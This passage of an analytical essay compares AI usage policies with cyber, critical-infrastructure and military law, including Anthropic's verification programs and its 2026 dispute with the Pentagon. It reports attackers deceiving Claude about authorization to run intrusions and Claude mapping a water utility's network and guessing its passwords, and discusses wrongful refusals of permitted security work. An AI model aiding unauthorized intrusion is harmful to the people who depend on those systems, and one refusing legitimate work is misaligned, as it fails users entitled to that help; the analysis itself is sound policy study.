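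The department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) gives the official history of what followed. The bureau received almost 300 comments, many of which said that the rule could cripple legitimate research. It dropped the proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. They refused to narrow the wording in 2016 but agreed to three changes in December 2017:

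- The software control now covered programs for "command and control" of intrusion software, rather than anything that operated or communicated with it.
- The technology controls no longer applied to people who were disclosing a vulnerability or responding to a cyber incident.
- Products limited to basic software updates were exempt.

The definition of intrusion software stayed the same. Symantec's director of government affairs told CyberScoop that the changes addressed some of the worst effects but that the definition was still far too broad.

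After more than eight years, the United States put its own version into effect in March 2022. It lets companies export the controlled items to most countries without a license, unless they know or have reason to know that someone will use the item against an information system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". The rule therefore depends on authorization, as computer crime law does. Bratus and colleagues had made a similar proposal in 2014, to control software that secretly sends data out of a computer without the informed permission of its user or administrator.

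The interim version drew only 12 comments, but one company still objected that it would have to check whether foreign researchers had government ties before discussing flaws with them. The bureau kept the requirement in the final rule because hostile governments could otherwise get the tools through those researchers.

The control had some use. The European Union had intrusion software on its list from 2015, and in 2016 Italy revoked the general export license of Hacking Team, a company notorious for selling spyware to abusive governments. But officials had a few spyware vendors in mind and wrote a definition that covered much of the security industry, because both used the same techniques. An AI classifier that flagged every request to alter a running program would be too broad for the same reason.

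In 2026 the US government also applied export controls to AI models. Anthropic reported a directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and has since released newer versions of both. An order suspending specific models doesn't have to define a dangerous technique, but it also cuts off everyone using them for defense.

### The cyber clauses in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic added a section on attacks against computers and networks to its usage policy in September 2025, after its models began working as agents that could write and run code. In the current version, the section's heading ends with "Without Authorization", and six of its eight clauses include that condition in some form. The two exceptions are the clauses on malware and on denial of service, which means flooding a system with traffic until it stops working.

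| Conduct | Anthropic, November 2026 | Budapest Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or exploiting flaws | Banned without the owner's authorization | Access without right is a crime, but finding a flaw is not a separate offense |
| Intercepting communications | Making or installing tools for it is banned without the owner's authorization | A crime if done without right |
| Creating malware | Banned, whoever owns the target | A crime if the program is mainly for an offense and its maker intends one |
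| Denial of service | Banned, whoever owns the target | A crime if it seriously hinders a system without right |

Flat bans on malware and denial of service are reasonable given who is likely to ask, since few honest people want working ransomware. But the bans can also block legitimate tests. Some companies rehearse their response to ransomware with an imitation, and an online shop may flood its own website with traffic to see whether it can handle a holiday sale.

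The section ends with an exception that might help them. Anthropic permits security research, testing and tool development if the user owns or operates the system, has the owner's authorization, or is working within the scope of a bug bounty program, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The exception applies to the whole section, so it seems to cover the two flat bans too. However, the policy's section on fraud also bans malware, without any exception, and Anthropic's program for verified security professionals forbids denial-of-service attacks even for them. The shop therefore might not get help even if it is right about the policy.

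In another respect, the policy is stricter than the practice of federal prosecutors. Anthropic prohibits users from even discovering vulnerabilities without the owner's authorization, and its exception, unlike the 2022 rule, makes no allowance for good faith. The student who checked her hospital's website could expect prosecutors not to charge her, but using Claude for the check would have broken Anthropic's rule.

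Ownership can also be unclear. A researcher who studies a copy of a commercial program on her own laptop owns the laptop but not the program. Thousands of people may have written an open-source program, and millions may run it. The exception for systems that a user owns or operates probably covers both cases, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

Ownership is a poor test of authorization when one person owns a device and another uses it. Suppose a husband bought his wife's phone and wants to install software that copies her messages to him. He could claim to be the "system owner", and the clause on interception would then permit the software. However, Anthropic's separate section on surveillance prohibits tracking a person's communications without their consent.

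### The same request from three people

Suppose three people each give Claude the address of a dental chain's booking website and ask it to find a way to see other patients' appointments. One manages the chain's computer systems. Another is a freelancer in its bug bounty program, which covers the booking pages but not the payment system. The third is a thief who wants to sell the patients' details.

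Under both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Anthropic's policy, the manager and the freelancer may look for the flaw because they have permission, while the thief may not. But all three send Claude the same message, and Claude would find the same flaw for each of them.

Asking the users to explain themselves helps only a little. Bug bounty programs usually publish their rules, so the thief can paste them into the conversation and pose as a participant. If the program is open to everyone, he arguably has permission to look for the flaw as long as he follows its rules. He breaks the rules when he downloads and keeps the patients' details, perhaps a week after his conversation with Claude. The freelancer can also lose her permission by following the flaw from the booking pages into the payment system.

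Some attackers lie about authorization. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations. The group had told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests.

A threat modeler would look at the flaw rather than the person, as with the locksmith's bypass. But the manager most needs to know about the rarest and most damaging flaws.

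### Verified access at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies can rarely tell from a message whether its sender has permission, so they have begun to check senders in advance. Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 and had changed it considerably by October.

The application began as a short form for people whose legitimate work had triggered the filters, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. Organizations whose agreements prevented Anthropic from storing their conversations were ineligible. By July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described two kinds of blocked activity. "Prohibited" activities, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, were almost always malicious, and Anthropic blocked them for everyone. "High risk dual use" activities, such as exploiting a vulnerability, also had defensive uses, and approved applicants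 could do them. All approved applicants had the same level of access.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced this with three levels on October 6. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply for it with a government ID and sometimes a live selfie. Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing and exploit development, but only for organizations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

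Anthropic mostly accepts evidence of reputation for Red Team Access. A testing firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with professional certificates, and proof of recent work. Companies with their own testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

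Anthropic therefore checks who the tester is more than whether a particular test is authorized. It knows that the firm exists and has something to lose, and it takes the firm's word that the client agreed to the test. This is much better than taking an anonymous user's word, but an approved firm could misread its contract, or an employee could use the firm's access to spy on an ex-girlfriend. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, except for some organizations that already have an exemption. Some activities remain off-limits at every level, including extortion, the mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious purpose.

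The program also favors people with credentials. A self-taught teenager who finds serious flaws can get Defense Access at most, although many good security researchers started out that way.

Verification has not eliminated wrongful refusals. Anthropic said in July that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and in October that approved users might still encounter blocks on permitted work. It gave no rate for either error. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes an encouraging but single case, in which Claude blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved them about three hours later. In October the target wait was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but heavy demand was making the Red Team Access wait longer.

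Anthropic can also reject applicants because of their customers. An earlier October version of the program page said that Anthropic was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities. Anthropic treats work for police and intelligence agencies as a reason for caution even though American computer crime law exempts those agencies' lawful hacking. A government's own testing team can still apply.

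Another way to handle the missing information is to give users results instead of access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user can steer a model directly. In Claude Security, a product for businesses, Mythos 5 scans the customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask it to write an exploit. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a precise description of a flaw is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns, so it still matters whether the customer has permission to scan the code.

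OpenAI announced a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. OpenAI warned at the time that its filters might mistake legitimate security work for misuse and send those requests to a less capable model. In April it expanded the program and offered some verified defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that it had trained to refuse fewer security requests.

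### Capability thresholds and test results

Frontier safety frameworks treat cyberattacks as something a model might make easier, and their thresholds do not depend on whether the access is authorized. METR's comparison lists some kind of cyber threat for every one of the 12 companies except South Korea's Naver.

Many threat models divide an attack into stages. A common version has seven, from researching the target, through breaking in and installing malware, to stealing or destroying data. Analysts at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin published it in 2011 as the "cyber kill chain", after a military term for the steps in finding and striking a target. In this case, threat modelers borrowed a military description of how attacks work rather than a rule about who may carry them out.

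Dividing an attack into stages shows where a model would make a difference. If a gang can already write convincing scam emails but can't find its way around a company's network, a model that improves the emails adds little, while one that can navigate the network could turn many failed attacks into successful ones. The effect also depends on the attacker. An intelligence service has experts for every stage, so a model might mainly help it attack faster and on a larger scale, whereas a beginner might gain the ability to attack at all.

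A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Meta's approach, as METR quotes it, puts more weight on what else attackers could use. Its most serious threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe.

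Recent results are high by any of these standards. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing the model generally, the company gave a small group of organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix critical software before attackers had comparable tools.

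The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model, Mythos Preview, on a simulated company network in which a complete takeover took 32 steps. The model finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No one was defending the network, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do against an alert security team. Other models followed quickly. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High".

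These scores don't depend on who uses the model, so a company can use them to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but not which customers should be exempt from them. Anthropic addressed this in 2026 by selling closely related models on different terms. It released Fable 5 widely but blocked dual-use cyber work on it, and limited Mythos 5 to selected defenders and products such as Claude Security.

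## Critical infrastructure

Breaking into a company's computers is a crime because the owner didn't agree to it. Governments put power companies in a separate category, critical infrastructure, because millions of people who don't own their computers depend on them. AI companies and regulators now use this category too. Some of their rules prohibit using AI to attack infrastructure, and others restrict using AI to run it.

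### The American definition

U.S. law (42 U.S.C. § 5195c(e)) defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or national public health or safety. Congress passed this definition in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks.

The idea of critical infrastructure began as a way to choose military targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Between the world wars, American and British theorists suggested that bombers could win a war efficiently by destroying the enemy's industry. During World War II, Allied planners looked for the few factories and supply lines whose loss would cripple the Axis economies, but they repeatedly struggled to find them.

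In 1996 President Clinton issued an executive order that named eight kinds of infrastructure, including electricity, water and banking, and set up a commission to study threats to them. A 1998 directive defined critical infrastructure as systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". Later presidents applied the term more broadly, and the 16 sectors in a 2013 directive include hotels and shops.

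President Biden replaced the 2013 directive in April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22, which kept the 16 sectors. The memorandum was still the current guidance in March 2026. By then the Trump administration had ended the legal arrangement that let companies and agencies discuss weaknesses in private, and it wanted the states to take over much of the work. Federal agencies were still using the sector names in August 2026.

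### What the sectors are for

A sector label mainly determines which federal agency a company deals with, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for water or the Treasury for banks. Owners identify themselves as members of a sector, and most of the cooperation is voluntary, so a broad label does little harm. For example, the food and agriculture sector includes businesses that serve food, so a sandwich shop belongs to a critical infrastructure sector even though its closure would not endanger the country.

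Officials had much more trouble listing individual critical assets. The Department of Homeland Security's database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, as states nominated sites that included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco listed its light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations separately.

Congress then ordered a stricter list, which had 1,404 assets by May 2021, including 88 in the top tier. Officials and companies told government auditors that this list was of little use either. One reason was that an attack on many small sites could matter nationally even if no single site met the criteria.

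The label's legal effect depends on who uses it. A hacker who disrupts critical infrastructure can get a longer sentence under guidelines that require the system to be "vital" but leave out the word "debilitating". In 2020, some states used a federal list of critical infrastructure workers to decide which workplaces could stay open during the pandemic. A 2022 law will require many companies in the 16 sectors to report cyberattacks, and the draft rule would cover many of them because of their size. None of these uses requires anyone to work out the steps by which an attacker could cause a blackout.

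### The EU and China

The EU's AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 directive on protecting critical services. The directive defines it as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, necessary for providing an essential service. An essential service is one that is crucial for vital functions of society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. The directive covers 11 sectors, including energy, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure.

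This test is easier to meet than the American one. A town of 3,000 people cannot get drinking water without its pumping station, so the station is probably necessary for an essential service, but losing it would not debilitate the United States.

China's 2021 regulations cover "critical information infrastructure", meaning important networks and information systems in fields such as energy, finance and transport. The regulator for each industry writes the criteria, decides which systems qualify and notifies their operators, who then have extra security duties. Operators in China therefore know whether the rules apply to them, which American operators may have to guess.

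China's definition also counts harm from leaked data, whereas the American definition mentions only "incapacity or destruction". Spies who copied an AI company's most advanced model could seriously damage national security without disabling anything.

### Rules against attacking infrastructure

Anthropic's usage policy forbids helping to destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure, gaining unauthorized access to critical systems, and interfering with military bases. It gives examples of critical infrastructure but does not define the term.

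Those examples have shifted from particular components toward whole sectors. In June 2024 Anthropic named air traffic control, voting machines and healthcare databases. The current policy instead lists transportation systems, election systems and healthcare systems, and adds emergency services and medical devices.

Medical devices fit the American definition badly. Someone who tampers with one patient's insulin pump could kill him without affecting the country's public health. Anthropic's example of medical devices makes more sense as a rule about protecting life. The federal scheme does include election systems and military bases, under the government facilities sector, which has nearly 900,000 buildings and other structures.

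The clause on military bases is unusually broad because it doesn't require damage, a crime or unauthorized access. Residents who used Claude to prepare a lawsuit against night flights at an air base would be trying to interfere with its operation, in the ordinary sense of "interfere". Anthropic probably means sabotage, since the section's heading is about compromising infrastructure.

### Rules about running it with AI

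Meta's Llama 4 policy forbids using the model for the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery", as part of a ban on activities that risk death or injury. A water company engineer can therefore break the rule by using the model to help run a treatment plant, even if the aim is to keep the water clean.

The scope of Meta's ban is unclear. It covers uses "related to" operating infrastructure, which could include summarizing a pump manual. But the ban's heading is about death and injury, so a company could argue that the ban doesn't cover harmless office work. Meta doesn't define critical infrastructure or provide an exception for work that an engineer supervises.

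The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker must then manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it.

The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. Oddly, an AI system that runs the pumps would not fit this description, because the water supply can't function without it. But the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people, so a cautious utility would treat the pump controller as high-risk.

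Anthropic has separate rules for AI that controls equipment, and they depend on what the equipment can do. If Claude runs an industrial process that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude, and the equipment's limits on things like pressure and temperature must work independently of Claude. These rules don't apply if Claude only monitors the equipment, or if a qualified person reviews Claude's commands before they are carried out.

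The critical infrastructure clause in Anthropic's general rules forbids attacking infrastructure but not running it. Anthropic blurs this distinction in a reminder that describes the general rules as prohibiting "actions related to weapons, critical infrastructure, violence, and surveillance". Taken literally, the reminder would forbid running a power plant safely as well as sabotaging one.

### Five test cases

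| Case | US sector | Anthropic's ban on attacks | Meta's ban on operation | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital billing system | Health care | Covers unauthorized access | Unclear | Not as infrastructure |
| Small town's water controller | Water | Covers it | Covers it | Yes, if the AI is a safety component |
| Cloud provider | Information technology | Doesn't name it | Unclear | Yes, if the AI is a safety component |
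| AI data center | Probably information technology | Doesn't name it | Unclear | Perhaps, depending on whom it serves |
| Grid operator's maintenance model | Energy | Doesn't prevent it | Probably covers it | Only if the AI is a safety component |

A failure in one hospital's billing system usually only delays bills. Classing the system as critical infrastructure makes it look more dangerous than it is, and there is little reason to keep AI away from it. A failure at a billing company that serves thousands of hospitals can do much more harm. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims. Pharmacies had trouble filling prescriptions, and many clinics went weeks without income.

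The town's water controller, by contrast, is arguably too small to count under the American definition, yet it could make a few thousand people ill. Anthropic and Meta both handle this case sensibly by ignoring the national standard and naming or implying water systems in general.

Neither company mentions cloud providers, although many of the systems they do mention run on cloud servers. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud service disrupted banks, apps and government websites in several countries. Someone ranking infrastructure by the consequences of disruption would probably put the largest cloud providers near the top. Anthropic's general rules on hacking still cover attacks on them, and its examples of infrastructure aren't exhaustive.

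The importance of an AI data center depends on what it does. A week's outage delays a product if the center trains new models, but an outage could endanger patients if hospitals rely on the models it runs. EU law covers companies that provide data center services to others but not a company's private data center, so a developer that trains models in its own building may not be covered.

A data center can also endanger the grid that supplies it. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power at almost the same time. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to reduce generation to keep it stable. An attacker who could trigger that switch could disturb the grid without breaking into a power company. The sector list does not show this risk because it puts computing and energy under separate agencies.

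The policies disagree most clearly about a grid operator that uses a model to read sensor data and recommend which transformers to replace, with an engineer making the decision. Anthropic's rules allow this without extra controls, but Meta's wording probably forbids it, or at least gives the operator's lawyers a reason to. A bad recommendation would have modest consequences because the engineer can reject it. The greater danger may be that the model's list of the grid's weakest transformers would be very useful to a saboteur.

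### AI and industrial control systems

The most important devices in these cases are programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open valves, run pumps and switch machines on and off. An industrial security specialist told Sabin (2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*) that attackers used to have to get the devices themselves or study the manuals at length. AI reduces the time and expertise they need.

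One well-documented case is an attack on the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) dates the campaign to between December 2025 and February 2026 and lists Claude and OpenAI's GPT models among the attackers' tools. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, which investigated the attack, describes how the attackers had Claude survey the utility's office network after they broke in. Claude found a server that connected the office systems to the industrial ones.

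According to Cybersecurity Dive, the attackers had not given Claude any background on industrial control systems. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation and generated likely passwords, some of them based on the utility's own details. The passwords didn't work, and Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that the attackers never got into the control network. The case is good evidence that a model can find a route toward the machinery without anyone telling it to look for one, but no evidence that the model could have operated the pumps.

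The 2026 attacks on US water systems did more damage, but AI's part in them is less certain. The federal cybersecurity agency said that over 100 systems were targeted in July (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation.

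In August, five federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against one family of Siemens industrial controllers. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes scripts that could read and change a controller's memory while posing as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies thought the attackers were mostly exploring and preparing for later disruption, but did not say who was responsible (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, 2026). The warning doesn't establish that AI caused any of the boil-water notices.

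Tests suggest that the best models can plan such attacks reliably. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack, making 2,520 attempts in all. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time. The best American model with downloadable weights succeeded 5% of the time, and the best foreign one 36%.

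Frenos tested only planning, so nobody knows how many of the plans would have worked on real equipment. The company also sells security testing to industrial firms and did not name the models, which makes the results hard to check. But it used a fairly simple setup, and its researchers thought better tools could have raised the scores.

### The case for broad labels

A company could try to replace the sector labels with a list of the components whose failure would do the most harm, but such lists have a discouraging history. In 1943 American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, with heavy losses, because planners believed German industry couldn't do without them. The official postwar survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

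Accidents have shown that a short list of critical infrastructure can also leave out important facilities. Few people would have listed a gas pumping station in rural Michigan, but a fire at one in January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, nearly brought down the state's gas supply. The governor asked residents to turn down their heating, and carmakers stopped production.

Attackers can also be unaware of which component matters. In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. They did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down for five days as a precaution. A rule that protected only control systems would not have covered the computers they attacked. The Monterrey attackers also started in an office network.

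A classifier usually has even less information than the attacker about whether a target is critical infrastructure. The Siemens controllers in the August warning run equipment in factories, power plants, waterworks and food plants. A request for a script that reads such a controller's memory may come from an engineer at a brewery or from someone who has found a town's pumps on the internet. A filter that required proof that the controller was critical would miss most attacks.

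This is a good argument for a broad ban on attacks, which barely affects honest users because legitimate businesses in any industry have no need to sabotage others. It is a much weaker argument for a broad ban on running infrastructure with AI. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, and CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that they often lack defenses. A small utility with no security staff could use a free model to check its controllers' settings, but Meta's wording gives it a reason not to.

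## Military use, autonomous weapons and "lawful use" clauses

Most of the rules described so far borrow individual categories from law. A lawful-use clause in a contract instead lets a customer use a model for any purpose the law allows, so the permitted uses change as legislators add or repeal laws. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, demanded such a clause from its AI suppliers. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep two limits of its own, on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the department excluded it as a supplier.

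### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which is department policy rather than an act of Congress. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. A missile that steers itself toward a particular aircraft is only semi-autonomous if a pilot chose that target.

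Officials and researchers often sort weapons by the operator's place in a decision "loop":

- With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, like the pilot's missile.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Some warships have guns that shoot down incoming missiles this way, because sailors could not approve each shot in time.
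- With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects targets and nobody supervises it. Israel's Harpy drone circles an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the radar.

The directive bans none of these. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. Many people think a person must also approve each attack, but the Congressional Research Service explains that judgment does not require manual control.

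Suppose a commander sends drones over an area of desert with orders to destroy any tank they find in the next hour. She has good intelligence that all the tanks there belong to the enemy and that no civilians are nearby. She may well have exercised appropriate judgment over every strike, even though she didn't choose the individual targets. Sending the same drones over a town would probably not show appropriate judgment. The directive sets no fixed level of judgment for either case, but she must follow the law of war and her rules of engagement in both.

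The rest of the directive is mostly procedure, so it works more like a licensing system than a prohibition. Developers must test a weapon's hardware and software under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised defenses against sudden missile attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

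The secretary of defense can also change it. Congress requires notice within 30 days of any change and yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, but the secretary does not need its approval. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the department's use of AI models or on how reliable those models must be.

### Earlier changes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI was one of two Anthropic competitors that had already loosened their military rules. Until January 2024, its usage policy listed "military and warfare" among prohibited uses. OpenAI then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. It said some national security work fit its mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency. After the change, an army could use ChatGPT to plan truck maintenance, which the old wording had arguably forbidden.

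Google's change went further. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and its new principles instead call for human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

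In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

### Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon

Anthropic's public usage policy lets the company tailor its restrictions for government customers, and the terms for the Pentagon show how large such an exception can be. As of January 2026, they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

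Anthropic could not enforce these limits itself and relied on the department to honor them. It could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

The public policy, which bans weapons design and unauthorized hacking, was a poor guide to what the Pentagon could do with Claude. Klyman had warned about such private arrangements in 2024. In this case, much of the detail became public because the two sides went to court.

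### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also said publicly that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, though not with today's models. This argument is close to a threat model because it concerns what a particular system does under particular conditions,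 and it could stop applying as the system improves.

Anthropic's surveillance argument was partly about reliability, because it worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its larger point was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". A more reliable model would make that problem worse. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so it might have kept some limit even on a model that worked perfectly.

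On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry. In a memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Two incidents made the negotiations harder, and the two sides give different accounts of both. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Amodei said Anthropic had never tried to restrict the use of its technology in an ad hoc way. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

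The other incident followed the January 3 US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and reportedly used Claude. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports in the court record identified as the Maduro operation. Michael wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Before the department acted, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

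Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the department would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

The department said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. WFMD quoted its spokesman as saying it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the two sides were arguing mainly about who would decide on future uses. The spokesman's wording also left room for some autonomous weapons, since a human is involved when a commander launches a drone and lets it pick its own targets.

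Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth signed a formal determination that excluded Anthropic under two laws. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

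### Two laws and two rulings

Because the determination relied on two laws, Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | District court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
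| Does motive matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

Judge Rita Lin in California held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company's open insistence on contract terms is not such an act. She also found little evidence of danger. The government had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it. The department would also test any new version before it replaced the old one. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and relied mainly on its lack of trust in the company.

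Lin also faulted the procedure. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that milder measures would not work and to explain this to Congress. The department asserted that they would not work but did not discuss any specific measures. Its regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government did not defend Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorized it. Lin confirmed that the department is free to choose another AI supplier.

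The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a later and broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, explains that much depended on two verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. Anthropic trains each version of Claude to behave in certain ways and could train a later one to refuse some military tasks. Under these definitions, this creates a risk that Anthropic will manipulate Claude to deny its function, even if the company means well, because the law, the majority wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

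Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports how the court responded to the point that installed models don't change. The court said the department could not use AI systems that stayed "trapped in amber", so it would always need the next version, which Anthropic would have trained.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" means something similar to "sabotage" and equally deceptive because it comes at the end of a list that includes that word. She did not think Congress had meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions, and she warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

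The majority has a reasonable point about the text. Congress wrote "an adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other, and the panel said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. A soldier whose software refuses an order also faces the same problem whatever the programmer's motive. But under the majority's reading, a secretary could describe many software companies as likely to "manipulate" a product and "deny" some function, because most of them control how their products work, update them and limit their use by license.

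Both courts applied the same First Amendment to the same events, so the different statutes cannot explain their disagreement about free speech. In the passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the appeals court pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept giving it work. The Pentagon acted only after the company rejected the clause. Lin thought the refusal alone could not explain the Pentagon's action, since the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

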